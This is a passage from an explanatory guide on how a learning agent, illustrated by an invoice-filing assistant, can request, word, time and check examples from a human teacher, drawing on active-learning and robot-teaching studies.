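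The assumption is risky for the invoice agent, because the bookkeeper was just doing her job while the recorder was on. A bookkeeper who wanted to teach the simple currency rule would be unlikely to pick an invoice that was also large and from a new supplier, so an agent that assumed she was teaching would suspect that all three features are required. The agent should make this inference only from examples that she chose in answer to a request, and cautiously even then, since 6.6 per cent of the labels in Ouyang and Frank's study were wrong.

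### Setting the starting situation

An agent that wants to choose the example itself can set the starting situation and leave the rest to the person. Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me an Example Like This*, do this for an agent that learns to steer to a goal through trial and error, with a limited number of demonstrations to help. Their method, EARLY, has the agent try the task from some starting position and calculate how wrong its expectations were at each step t:

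δₜ = rₜ + Q(next step) − Q(this step)

Here rₜ is the reward for the step, and Q is the agent's estimate of the total reward still to come. The agent's uncertainty about a starting position is the average size of δ over the attempt that began there. The agent remembers its last 20 starting positions. If the newest attempt ranks in the top 35 to 55 per cent for uncertainty, depending on the task, the agent requests a demonstration from the most uncertain position in its memory, which may not be the newest. The person then steers from there to the goal.

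A complete demonstration takes longer than a brief takeover, but a takeover requires a person to stand by the whole time, and the task must be rewound a few moments so that they can see what is happening. With 60 demonstrations from a route-planning program, EARLY matched the expert on the easiest of three tasks after about 40,000 steps of practice. An agent that requested brief takeovers needed about 80,000, and one that received all its demonstrations in advance, from evenly spread positions, needed about 97,000. On the two harder tasks, only EARLY matched the expert within 100,000 steps.

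Eighteen people then used a joystick to demonstrate the easiest task, and EARLY again learned fastest. Using EARLY took less than half as much of their time as choosing the starting positions themselves, and they found it less mentally demanding. All of them had some experience of machine learning, yet they disagreed about which positions would help. Half spread the positions evenly, four looked for critical spots with several equally good routes, and the rest chose at random at least part of the time.

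It is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from choosing good positions, because the agent that got its demonstrations in advance used a different learning algorithm, and Hou and colleagues did not test EARLY with randomly chosen positions. EARLY's uncertainty score also treats an unexpected success like an unexpected crash. The method requires the person to start exactly where the agent asks, which is easy in a simulation but harder with a real robot.

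An office agent rarely gets a reward for each step, so it would need another way to find the situations it handles badly. But the same form of request would work well in an office. If the agent doesn't know how to split the landlord's invoice between two cost centres, it can open that invoice and ask the bookkeeper to take over from that point. Unlike a label query, this request doesn't require the agent to guess the possible answers.

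### Separating the rules with a near miss

When the agent does have a list of possible rules, it can look through the forty waiting invoices for one on which the rules disagree. The best choice is usually an invoice that about half the rules would send to Review, because either answer then rules out about half of them. This is the simplest case of expected information gain, in which the rules are equally likely and the answers are reliable. If such an invoice is always available, the agent can identify the right rule among eight with three answers, or among a thousand with ten. The bookkeeper's answer also gets some of her work done, since the invoice was already waiting.

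Suppose the rule might require any combination of foreign currency, large amount and new supplier. Eight rules then fit the first recording, from one that requires all three to one that requires none and sends everything to Review. Requesting a 1,400-pound invoice from a new supplier would eliminate four rules whichever folder it goes to, because half of the rules require a foreign currency. A 400-pound invoice from a new supplier changes both the currency and the amount, so only two of the eight rules would send it to Review. The other six would send it to the ordinary folder, and if it goes there, all six remain possible.

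The most useful case here differs from a known example in one respect. If it turns out not to belong to the category, it is a near miss, an idea from Winston's thesis *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). In a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, Winston compares a model structure with another that lacks the support relations between its blocks. Because this is the only important difference, a program can conclude that the support is essential.

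A near miss can also protect the agent against rules that it has never thought of. Suppose again that the bookkeeper sends invoices to Review when they have no purchase order number. The agent makes three copies of the recorded invoice, changing the currency to pounds in one, the amount to 400 euros in another and the supplier to a familiar one in the third. None of the copies has a purchase order number, so she would send all three to Review. That rules out currency, amount and supplier as requirements. Either any one of the three warning signs is enough, or she is using a rule that the agent hasn't considered. She would also send a fourth copy with none of the warning signs to Review, which would show that she is using another rule. By contrast, when the agent chose real invoices for their expected information gain, it became wrongly certain that the amount was what mattered.

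This works only because the copies preserve details the agent didn't know were important. A real invoice that matches the recorded one on two features may differ from it in a dozen others. The agent has to choose between an invented case that isolates one feature and a real one the bookkeeper will find natural.

### Cases that people cannot judge

Invented cases can be too ambiguous for people to answer. Baum and Lang developed a method that learned from the answers to cases it made up. It did well on artificial problems where a program supplied the answers, including some on which standard training had stalled after 150 hours of computing. In 1992 they reported trying it on handwritten digits, with people answering instead. To find the boundary between a 5 and a 7, the method would show people something like a random-looking blur halfway between the two, and they had to say which it was.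 They couldn't do so reliably, and the attempt failed.

Better image generation might not have made it work. The learner asks about cases on the border between categories, and the person may have no answer for those. An invoice for exactly 1,000 from a supplier the firm last used nine years ago might be the most useful example for the agent to ask about, but the bookkeeper has never had to decide when an old supplier counts as new again. If she makes up an answer, the agent will learn a rule she doesn't have.

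*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a related difficulty with medical images. A program may know which features it wants to ask about but be unable to produce a realistic X-ray that shows them. Angluin suggests that a more general question may then be more reasonable. For the invoice agent, that would be a feature query. If the agent makes up an invoice instead, it should change only details that could plausibly have been different, such as the supplier's name, and label the invoice as made up so that nobody pays it.

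### Asking for a counterexample

The agent can also state its rule and ask for a counterexample: "I would send every invoice over 1,000 to Review and nothing else. Can you show me one where that's wrong?" Angluin calls this an equivalence query. The learner proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a case the rule gets wrong. The bookkeeper might answer with the landlord's £200 invoice, which she sent to Review because the bank details had changed. She doesn't need to know which features the agent has considered, so asking for a counterexample is a good way to discover one it has missed.

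What the agent learns depends heavily on which counterexample it gets. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. Suppose that exactly one of 40 suppliers needs checking. The agent guesses Adams Ltd, and the bookkeeper replies that Adams invoices are fine. That eliminates one supplier, and if she keeps answering this way, the agent may need 39 guesses. But every wrong guess also has a second counterexample, an invoice from the supplier that does need checking, which would identify that supplier at once. If she picked between the two at random, the agent would make only about two wrong guesses on average.

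The agent can do better by saying which kind of example it wants: "Can you show me an invoice that should go to Review but that my rule would miss?" It should also ask where the invoice belongs, which matters when there are twelve folders, though not when there are only two. Braverman and colleagues study learners that are told only that an answer was wrong, as when someone flags a chatbot's reply. With k possible answers, such a learner needs, in the worst case, about k log k times as many rounds as one that is told the right answer.

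Counterexamples alone are not always enough. Angluin (1990) proves in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that no efficient method can learn all rules built from "and" and "or" exactly from equivalence queries alone. The 1988 paper gives an efficient method that combines equivalence and label queries to learn rules in which no condition is negated, such as "foreign and over 1,000, or from a new supplier". An agent would do well to alternate between the two, using a counterexample to find out that its rule is wrong and label queries to find out why.

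The bigger practical problem is that the bookkeeper may be wrong when she answers "No, that looks right". Angluin doubts that a human expert can answer equivalence queries correctly, and the bookkeeper would have to consider every invoice she might ever receive. As a substitute, Angluin proposes testing the rule on randomly drawn cases whose answers are known. If a rule is wrong about at least 5 per cent of invoices, the chance that it gets n random ones right is at most 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 59. The agent could therefore check its rule against 59 randomly chosen invoices that she filed last year, without asking her anything. That would catch most common mistakes, and the agent could save its question for the rare ones.

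### Searching for rare cases

An agent that asks about whatever it is unsure of also misses rare cases, because it can't be unsure about a kind of invoice it has never seen. Suppose one invoice in a thousand is a fake on a real supplier's letterhead. The agent may file it with complete confidence. If the agent asked about invoices at random instead, the bookkeeper would have to judge about 30,000 to find 30 fakes.

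Attenberg and Provost met this problem when they built filters to keep advertisements off web pages with content such as hate speech. *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (2009) compares labelling pages that the program selects with "guided learning", in which people search for examples of each category. In six collections of text, with 20 to 200 ordinary items for each rare one, guided learning improved the filter much faster. With the ratio in one collection raised to 10,000 to one, a program that asked about its least certain pages could not reliably find any rare ones in 10,000 requests.

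In these experiments, Attenberg and Provost simulated searching by drawing at random from pages whose categories they already knew. A person with a search engine would probably find the obvious examples first and might never think of the odd ones, but might also find especially informative ones. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge that the simulation could be biased in either direction.

They also looked at cost, since finding a page can take longer than judging one. For newsgroup posts, searching and labelling gave about equal value when a search cost eight times as much as a label. At that price, the best approach was to search first and switch to labelling the program's uncertain cases once further searches stopped helping much. In their experience with paid workers, finding several hundred pages of a rare kind cost only about twice as much per page as labelling. *Search Improves Label for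 Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) provides some theory for this, showing that for certain problems, a learner that can request both searches and labels does exponentially better than one that can request only labels.

The bookkeeper may not need to search for a fake invoice, since people tend to remember one that nearly cost them £9,000. The agent only has to ask whether she has ever received a fake and whether she still has it. It shouldn't treat what she finds as a fair sample, because it asked only for fakes. The agent can learn from them what a fake looks like, but not how many to expect next month.

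### How much to specify

The agent should name a specific invoice when it already has one for which its remaining rules give different results. The bookkeeper can't see those rules, and the teaching studies suggest that she would struggle to work through single changes even if she could. Naming the invoice also saves her from having to find one. A waiting invoice is the safest choice, but an edited copy, though odd, is worth using when the agent suspects that its list of rules is incomplete.

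When the agent knows what kind of example would be useful but only she can find one, it should describe the kind it wants: a Review invoice as different as possible from the last, an exception to its rule, or a fake. It should describe the example by things she can see on the page. It should also ask for a specific number of examples rather than "as few as possible", because people given only a rule of thumb didn't know when to stop.

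An open request makes most sense at the beginning, before the agent has any rules to tell apart. People nearly always start with a clear example of the category, which is what the agent needs first. Cakmak and Thomaz calculate that, with six yes-or-no features, a learner starting with no examples may need between 10 and 64 label queries to find a rule that requires some combination of those features. Once it has one example that fits the rule, it needs at most six. The invoice agent already has such an example from the bookkeeper's recording, so it has little reason to make an open request now.

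## Wording the request and choosing the moment

The invoice agent has decided which example it needs, but the bookkeeper hasn't seen its reasoning. She may not even remember the 1,400-euro invoice she filed while the recorder was on. The agent has to give her enough context to answer its question, but reading the request shouldn't take her longer than filing the invoice.

### What the request has to contain

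In *Phrasing Questions*, Kruijff and Brenner (2009) argue that a robot's question should make clear what it is about and what kind of answer it calls for. "What about this one?" does neither. The bookkeeper can't tell whether the agent is asking where the invoice goes, whether it is a duplicate or who should approve it, so she doesn't know whether to reply with a folder or a reason.

*How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso, 2009) judged a robot's questions by whether people answered them correctly. *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data* (Rosenthal and Dey, 2010) did the same for software agents. The second paper lists five things that earlier systems commonly varied: how much context the agent gave, the level of that context, whether it admitted uncertainty, whether it predicted an answer, and whether it asked for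 further feedback. In one of the paper's tests, people filed a stranger's e-mails into folders, which is much like filing someone else's invoices.

Experts in human–robot interaction predicted which combination of information would help people answer a robot's questions most accurately, but people did better with a different one. This happened both when a toy robot asked about the shapes of blocks and when a mobile robot asked about its location. Developers should therefore test several wordings on the kind of people who will answer.

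An agent asking for an example should at least describe the situation, say what it believes and what it is unsure of, and specify the form of answer it wants. When it asks the bookkeeper, the situation is the new invoice and the earlier one that raised the question. The agent believes the earlier invoice went to Review because of its currency, amount or supplier, but it is unsure which. It wants her to answer by filing the new invoice.

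The agent might do better to leave out its own guess. If it adds "I think this goes in Review", the user may simply agree, especially at the end of a long day. In a label query the agent can't avoid showing its guess, but in a demonstration query it can list the possible reasons without including the guess.

The form of answer matters because people misjudge what a machine will understand. Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) describes a robot that fetched things for people and asked a simple question when it was unsure which object they meant. It understood only the names of objects, but participants thought it could follow phrases such as "on the left", and some thought it might be tracking their gaze. By contrast, the people who taught the robot Simon to pour cereal left out useful qualifications because they doubted it would understand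 them. A modern agent can read almost any reply, but it may be unable to see what the bookkeeper sees, such as a note stuck to the paper copy.

### Choosing the words most likely to work

An agent can also treat wording as a calculation. In a method called inverse semantics, introduced by Tellex and colleagues, a robot that needs help considers several possible requests and picks the one most likely to get a person to do the right thing:

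best request = the wording r with the highest P(right action | r, situation)

The name comes from reversing language understanding, in which a program usually starts with a sentence and works out which action it describes. The robot instead starts with the action it needs and searches for a sentence that people will connect with that action.

*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions. The simplest, S₀, always says "Help me". S₁ uses the scene to choose words that match the wanted action, but it does not account for how a listener might interpret them. S₂ also has a model of the listener, so it can detect when a short description is ambiguous and choose a more specific one.

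Suppose the agent wants the bookkeeper to file a £300 invoice from Marlow Print, a new supplier, and the forty invoices include one from another new supplier. If she responds to "Help me" by filing an invoice at random, she has a 1 in 40 chance of picking the right one. "Please file the new supplier's invoice" describes the Marlow invoice correctly, so S₁ might choose it, but it fits two invoices and gives her only a 1 in 2 chance. S₂ would therefore choose "Please file the £300 invoice from Marlow Print". The formula as written doesn't penalise length, so a developer would also want to subtract something for the time it takes to read each request.

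The method needs some care when the agent wants an example. A broken-down robot knows what it wants the person to do, such as reconnect a particular part, but the invoice agent knows only which invoice it wants the bookkeeper to file, not which folder is correct. "Right action" therefore has to mean filing the Marlow invoice by her usual rule, whichever folder that leads to. If the agent instead chose the words most likely to make her pick Review, the folder it guessed, it would learn only how to get its guess confirmed.

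### Readers who know different things

S₂ has one model of the listener, but listeners vary. Ekpo and colleagues built an online game to measure how much this matters. One player, the speaker, saw what a robot needed and wrote a single request. Other players tried to carry it out without being able to ask what it meant. Regardless of their experience, players were called "experts" if they saw extra information on screen, such as labels on the robot's parts, and "novices" if they did not. The game tested requests for help rather than for teaching examples, but a request for an example can fail in the same way.

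The researchers had results from both expert and novice listeners for 321 requests. Experts succeeded with 76.9 per cent of them and novices with 60.1 per cent, although the wording was identical. The speakers had known what information a listener might lack. The gap held up in most statistical checks but was not significant when the researchers compared listeners' overall success rates (p = 0.076).

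It was widest in a task where listeners had to connect two robot parts with invented names such as "Vornak".

| How the request identified the parts | Requests | Experts who succeeded | Novices who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name only | 19 | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| By name and visible appearance | 43 | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| By visible appearance only | 43 | 85.7% | 68.8% |

People who described a part may have written better requests in other ways too, so the description may not fully explain the better results. But a novice can't find an unlabelled Vornak from its name alone. Experts didn't seem to mind when a request gave a part's colour or shape as well as its name.

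In another task, where listeners had to fetch an object in a building, the gap was small enough to be chance (p = 0.38), probably because novices could learn a room's name by walking in. Ekpo and colleagues conclude that a request should focus on what the person can't easily discover while doing the task. The agent's request to the bookkeeper should therefore focus on which rules it is deciding between, because she can't look those up. It can cover the invoice amount briefly, since she can open the invoice and read it.

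Novices also reported a higher workload on the tasks than experts did, at 47.4 out of 100 compared with 37.7. Both groups reported a lower workload when they found the requests clear.

Even a fluently written request can be harder for novices to follow than for experts. Ekpo and colleagues had three language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, write 24 requests for the same game, and 70 people tried to follow them. Experts succeeded 73.9 per cent of the time and novices 57.5 per cent. In every task, novices did better with the models' requests than earlier novices had done with requests written by people, but this compares separate studies with different participants. The models weren't told whether an expert or a novice would read each request, so the experiment doesn't show how well they can adapt a request to its reader.

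The researchers also adapted S₁ and S₂ to choose from the human-written requests, one for each of eight scenes. The requests S₁ chose worked for experts in seven scenes and for novices in two. Those S₂ chose worked for each group in five scenes. S₂ had learned from both kinds of listener without labels to distinguish them, and here it closed the gap partly by doing worse for experts. Eight scenes are too few to establish which method is better, but they show why a developer shouldn't aim only for equal results.

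An office agent usually has an advantage over these speakers, because it knows who will read its message. It can skip what the bookkeeper already knows and use her names for things, such as "supplier you haven't used before" instead of "vendor_status = 0". If she is on holiday and a temp is covering, the agent has to explain more, and some questions will have to wait until she returns.

### Naming what the agent is unsure of

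A robot can explain its difficulty by naming it or by demonstrating it. Merker and colleagues compared these in a study with twelve people, who taught a real robot arm to carry a mug of coffee to the edge of a table. The robot already had a set of demonstrations that covered one feature badly. The researchers told everyone that the mug should stay upright and close to the table, and away from electronics and people. They asked participants to focus on whatever the robot didn't understand. Each person then taught the robot after three kinds of request:

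- a bare request, "Show me how to move the mug to the edge of the table"
- a shown attempt, in which the robot first moved the mug the way it thought best and then asked for a demonstration
- a named feature, in which the robot said it was uncertain about, say, the distance to the laptop and asked for a demonstration that focused on it.

Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two features, distance to a person and distance to the laptop. The researchers measured how the true reward of the robot's chosen paths changed, on a scale where 1 is the difference in reward between the worst and best test paths.

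| | Bare request | Shown attempt | Named feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Overall workload (0–100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Mean length of a demonstration | 17.3 s | 14.6 s | 16.6 s |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only naming the feature led to an improvement, and its results differed significantly from those of both alternatives. The gain was small, about 2 per cent of the range. Surprisingly, when the robot didn't say what the demonstrations were for, three extra ones made it slightly worse.

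The differences in workload could be chance. Everyone pushed the same arm through the same motion the same number of times, so there was little room for naming the feature to save effort. (In the later study by the same researchers, explanations attached to preference queries did lower the workload.)

#### Why the robot weights the demonstrations

The improvement depended on how the robot used the new demonstrations. Someone who concentrates on the laptop may let the mug tilt. A robot that treats all its demonstrations alike will take the tilt as evidence that keeping the mug upright matters less, so it may lose something it had already learned.

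Merker and colleagues prevent this by giving the two sets of demonstrations different rationality parameters:

| | Named feature | Every other feature |
|---|---|---|
| β for the original demonstrations | low | high |
| β for the new demonstrations | high | low |

In their model, a demonstration reveals almost nothing about a feature whose β is close to zero. The new demonstrations therefore teach the robot about the laptop but hardly change what it learned about the tilt from the original ones. The robot fits one set of weights to both sets of demonstrations, and each set counts in proportion to its size. The researchers used simulated feedback to choose the low and high values of β.

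This weighting accounts for most of the result. Without it, demonstrations given after the robot named a feature changed the reward by −0.017, almost exactly the same as after a bare request. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three kinds of request, naming a feature still produced the best results, but the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183). The study therefore gives only weak evidence that naming a feature gets people to give better demonstrations, and stronger evidence that a robot learns more when it interprets a demonstration in light of its request.

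Merker and colleagues argue that only the named request justifies the weighting, since after a bare request the robot can't know what the person was attending to. That is reasonable, but using the weighting after a bare request also seems to have helped in this study. Some of the benefit may come from preventing three new demonstrations from overwriting what the robot knew about everything else.

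The same applies to the invoices. If the agent asks for an invoice that shows how currency matters, and the bookkeeper picks one that also happens to come from a new supplier, the agent should learn about currency from it and conclude almost nothing about suppliers. It can only do this later if it stores each request with the answer. The weighting can also discard good information, because a careful person may have both kept the mug upright and avoided the laptop.

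#### One name, two meanings

People overwhelmingly reported emphasising the feature that the robot named, whereas after watching an attempt they often picked the wrong feature. But they interpreted the request differently. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer than they had before, while others kept as far away as they could.

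The averages hardly changed as a result. On the researchers' scale, the average distance to the person was 0.412 after a bare request and 0.418 when the robot named that distance, but the spread between participants rose from 0.022 to 0.099. Participants had in effect answered two different questions, and the robot could not tell which one each person had answered.

The agent should name the feature it is unsure about and say what about it is in doubt. If it says only "I'm unsure about the amount," the bookkeeper might think that it couldn't read the figure, or that it was asking for the limit for automatic payment. "I can't tell whether you put this in Review because it was over 1,000" leaves much less room for misunderstanding.

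Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the behaviour, and participants' comments support this. Those who preferred the shown attempt liked having something concrete to repair. One said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to start from nothing. Those who preferred the named feature liked knowing where to focus. An office agent could easily do both by displaying the invoice with the amount highlighted and asking about it in words.

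### Open and closed questions

When the agent wants a judgement, it can ask an open question, such as "How do you treat new suppliers?", or a closed one, such as "Does this go in Review?" People answer closed questions faster. *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this for a robot that looks for one particular object, such as a cabinet, in a building with several. The robot asked for descriptions, not examples, but it faced the same choice.

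Their robot collects candidates, usually at least five, then looks for a property that only some of them have. It asks whether the wanted cabinet has that property and drops every candidate that doesn't fit the answer. The invoice agent uses the same method to rule out half its list with one well-chosen invoice. In simulated searches, the robot found the right object 23.7 per cent of the time, averaging 2.2 yes/no questions. A robot that collected candidates in the same way but asked open questions about each one succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time, averaging 4.1 questions.

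Twenty people then answered both robots' questions online while looking at a picture of the target. The median answer took 2.69 seconds for a yes/no question and 9.25 seconds for an open one. All twenty preferred the yes/no questions overall and chose them in 96 of 100 individual comparisons.

The preference is less decisive than it looks, because each person answered 13 yes/no questions and 27 open ones. Kwon and colleagues kept the number of questions each robot had asked, which is fair as a test of whole systems. But at the median speeds, the yes/no questions would take about 35 seconds of clicking and the open ones more than four minutes of typing. People might have minded open questions less if there had been only 13 of them. Despite the extra time, 89 per cent of the typed replies had three Korean words or fewer.

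Closed questions are faster but have several drawbacks. One is that a wrong answer does more damage, because the robot discards every candidate the answer rules out and cannot recover them. When Kwon and colleagues reversed one simulated answer in five, the success rate of the robot asking closed questions fell from 23.7 to 17.1 per cent. With open questions, the rate fell only from 17.5 to 16.9 per cent, because the simulated user got only the requested detail wrong and the rest of the reply was still useful.

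"I don't know" was much less harmful. When it replaced one answer in five, the robot still succeeded 21.2 per cent of the time and asked 2.8 questions on average. An agent should therefore always offer this option, so that people don't have to guess. Some questions also have no clear answer. Two people can disagree about whether the same cabinet is light brown, as the bookkeeper and her manager might disagree about whether a supplier is new.

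Yes/no questions also work only if the truth is among the options. In 436 of the robot's 634 failures on one set of searches, the wanted object wasn't among the candidates it had collected, so it could not have chosen correctly. As a partial remedy, the robot goes back to look for another candidate if the user says no to a property that every candidate seems to have. The bookkeeper's rule about purchase order numbers poses the same problem, and a list of reasons to tick would hide that rule unless the list ended with "something else".

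Finally, a closed question doesn't let people add conditions, for example that a way of pouring cereal works only when the box is full. A sensible compromise is to add a space for comments. The bookkeeper can then answer with one click on most days and use the space when an invoice is odd.

### When to ask

An agent that asks about everything is tiresome and may be no more accurate. Researchers compared the fetching robot that people credited with too much understanding, which asked selectively, with one that always asked a question and one that never did. When the objects were close together, making it hard to tell which one the person meant, the selective robot was more accurate than the one that never asked. It was also faster than the one that always asked, with no significant loss of accuracy. When the objects were far apart, the selective robot was again faster than the one that always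 asked, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the three, so questions were worthwhile only when there was real doubt.

The agent can also let the person decide when to hear questions, as Cakmak and Thomaz did with their button, which worked best when teachers first gave two varied examples. This is polite and would suit a bookkeeper who is busy with payroll. But she can't see when the agent is stuck, so she may not think to invite questions until forty invoices have gone to the wrong place. The agent could show a small count of waiting questions for her to open when she chooses, and interrupt her only for urgent ones.

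The agent can also save its questions and ask them together. In a second study by Kwon and colleagues, twenty people did whatever they liked at a computer while a simulated robot explored and interrupted them with three yes/no questions about an object. In one session the questions came about a minute apart. In the other, the robot waited nearly three minutes and then asked all three back to back. Fourteen people preferred the single interruption, and the median answer took 5.28 seconds when the questions were batched and 6.27 when they were spread out. However, if people had no preference either way, a split at least that uneven would still happen about one time in nine, and only 12 of the 20 answered faster with batching. The study is weak evidence for batching, and it tested only a mild form of interruption, with three questions in about three minutes.

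Batching can mean asking all the questions in one sitting or sending them all in one message. Kwon and colleagues' robot asks its questions in one sitting but chooses each after hearing the last answer. An agent that sends several questions in one e-mail must choose them all in advance, and whether it needs more queries as a result depends on which rules it is considering. With three rival rules that have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the agent needs 1.5 label queries on average if it asks one at a time, and two if it sends them together. But if the rule could require any combination of the three warning signs, the agent can send its three edited copies of the recorded invoice in one message without needing more queries, because no answer affects which copy it should ask about next.

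Asking before starting work has a disadvantage too, because the agent doesn't yet know where it will have trouble. This may be why the robot in *ACE-CaP-0* did better with demonstrations on request than upfront. The invoice agent can avoid most of this problem by first filing every invoice on which its rules agree, then asking about the rest together before anyone pays them. If an invoice is due today, or if the next step can't be undone, the agent should ask about that invoice immediately.

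### A weak request and a strong one

Here is a request of the kind that an agent might send if nobody had thought about the wording:

> I'm having some trouble with the invoices. Could you give me a few more examples, or tell me how you'd like them handled?

In the first sentence, the agent says it is unsure but not about what, so the bookkeeper can't tell whether it is puzzled by one invoice or has failed to open the file. The second leaves the choice of examples to her, and she can't tell from "a few" how many are enough. In the last, the agent asks her to write out a policy she may never have put into words. It also doesn't say how urgent the request is, so she could reasonably leave it until Friday.

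A stronger request takes longer to read but much less time to answer. Suppose the agent has filed 31 of the 40 invoices and sends this about the rest:

| The request | Why the line is there |
|---|---|
| "I've filed 31 of today's 40 invoices. The other nine are on hold, and the first is due on Thursday." | She can see that nothing has gone wrong yet and that she can finish what she is doing. |
| "You recently put a 1,400-euro invoice from a new supplier in Review." | This reminds her of the case that raised the question, using details she can recognise. |
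| "I can't tell whether that was because it was in euros, because it was over 1,000 or because the supplier was new." | The agent says what it believes and exactly what is in doubt. It doesn't say which reason it favours. |
| "Please file the three attached invoices as you normally would: 400 euros from a supplier you use regularly, £5,000 from the landlord, and £300 from Marlow Print, who are new." | She knows what to do and how many times. Each invoice has only one of the three warning signs, and all three needed filing anyway. |
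| "If you're not sure about one, leave it where it is." | She doesn't have to invent an answer for a case she has never considered. |
| "If the reason was something else, please tell me in a few words." | This gives her a chance to mention purchase order numbers, which are not on the agent's list. |

If exactly one invoice goes to Review, the agent has good evidence for the matching rule. Sorting two invoices would be enough if one of the three simple rules were certain to be right, but the third takes her only another drag of the mouse and can expose a mistake in the list. If none goes to Review, she may require a combination of warning signs or be using a rule the agent hasn't thought of, and she may explain which in her comment. If two or three go there, more than one of the signs is probably enough on its own.

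The request would not work for a temp, who wouldn't know what is normally done and may not know who Marlow Print are. If the bookkeeper is away, the agent should ask the temp only to hold the nine invoices, or to find someone before Thursday who knows the rule.

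## Checking the example that comes back

The bookkeeper replies on Wednesday, but she hasn't opened the three attached invoices. She has filed another one from her own pile instead, perhaps thinking that any example would do. The agent has to decide whether this fills the gap. It can check whether the example addresses the request, whether it conflicts with earlier examples, whether it rules out any rival rules, and whether the revised behaviour works when tried. Here are the results for two invoices she might have filed, both from new suppliers:

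| Check | 1,900 dollars, filed in Review | 1,600 euros, filed in the ordinary folder |
|---|---|---|
| Does it address the request? | No. It has all three warning signs, and the agent asked about invoices with one each. | No, for the same reason. |
| Does it conflict with earlier examples? | No. | Yes. The recorded 1,400-euro invoice had the same three signs and went to Review. |
| Does it rule out rival rules? | No. They all predicted Review. | It contradicts every rule on the list. |
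| Does the revised behaviour work when tried? | There is nothing to revise. Each rule still reproduces both examples. | No rule on the list reproduces both examples. |

The dollar invoice is easier to mishandle. It is correct and agrees with everything so far, so an agent that looked only for errors would accept it and learn nothing from it. The agent should ask again for the three attached invoices and explain that the dollar invoice had all three warning signs at once.

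If the bookkeeper struggles to find an example that rules out the wrong interpretations, the agent can ask her a question that distinguishes between those that remain. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes a program, Socrates, that does this for photo editing. A user wants to blur every face except Alice's, but in the example photo Alice is also blonde and smiling, so several editing programs fit. Socrates looks for a situation where those programs would produce different edits, such as a photo where Alice isn't smiling but someone else is, and asks a multiple-choice question about it. People answered such questions correctly more often than they labelled examples correctly.

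The 1,600-euro invoice is either a slip or a sign that the list of rules is incomplete. Suppose the agent starts, as before, with a 10 per cent probability that the right rule is unlisted, and expects one slip in ten. This invoice raises that probability to 36 per cent, and another like it would raise it to 74 per cent. One conflict is therefore a reason to ask, but not to discard the list. Bobu and colleagues use similar reasoning in their test for missing features.

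### Coaching people towards compatible demonstrations

Robots often get conflicting demonstrations because people have different habits. To put a nut on a peg, one person moves the robot's arm across the table and then down, while another moves it down and then across. Both ways work, but a robot that learns mostly from one person and a little from the other may mix the two and fail. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to detect such conflicts.

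They train five neural networks on the original demonstrations. At each moment s of a new demonstration, they compare the person's action a with the robot's prediction π(s):

compatibility = 1 − min[(π(s) − a)² / λ, 1] if the five networks roughly agree, and 1 if they don't

If the networks disagree, the situation is new to the robot, so any action counts as compatible. In familiar situations, the score falls to zero when the squared difference reaches λ. With λ at 0.4, a squared difference of 0.1 scores 0.75.

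Gandhi and colleagues first used the score to filter demonstrations that people had already given. On a task with a square nut, the robot succeeded 38.7 per cent of the time before it received new data. One operator's demonstrations cut this to 27.3 per cent, and filtering them brought it back to 37.3. On a task that involved putting a hammer in a drawer, another operator's demonstrations cut success from 24.7 to 4.0 per cent, and it stayed at 4.0 after filtering. The paper's claim that filtering leaves the robot at least as good as before is therefore too strong.

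They then tried coaching. People watched five examples of the robot's existing style, then gave a demonstration while an indicator showed green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5 per cent of the actions scored zero, the program rejected the demonstration and showed the person the three worst stretches next to similar moments from an original demonstration.

| Success rate after training on | Round nut (16 people) | Hammer (4 people) | Sliding a fried egg onto a plate, real arm (4 people) |
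|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations only | 13.3% | 24.7% | 60% |
| With uncoached demonstrations added | 9.6% | 20.8% | 30% |
| With uncoached demonstrations, filtered | 9.7% | 22.0% | – |
| With coached demonstrations added | 15.7% | 31.8% | 85% |

Coaching did better than filtering, probably because a filter can only discard data. But in the hammer and egg studies, everyone gave their uncoached demonstrations first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The round-nut study used separate groups and found a smaller gain.

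### When the conflicting example is right

This method treats the original demonstrations as the standard, which Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge is a problem. In their example, if the first teacher pours the cereal before the milk, the robot will steer every later user towards doing the same.

It would be worse for the bookkeeper. If the agent's rival rules replaced the five networks, the method would accept either folder for the £300 invoice from Marlow Print, because the rules disagree about it. The rules agree about the 1,600-euro invoice, so she would get a red light when she revealed a real exception, for example that an invoice with a purchase order number doesn't need review. If she trusted the light, she might adopt the agent's mistake and move the invoice to Review.

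Coaching makes sense when people differ only in how they reach the same result, such as by dragging an invoice or using a keyboard shortcut. When the results differ, the agent should ask: "You put a 1,400-euro invoice from a new supplier in Review, but today you put a 1,600-euro one in the ordinary folder. Is there a difference I've missed, or is one in the wrong place?" Until the user answers, the agent should neither learn from the new example nor reject it.

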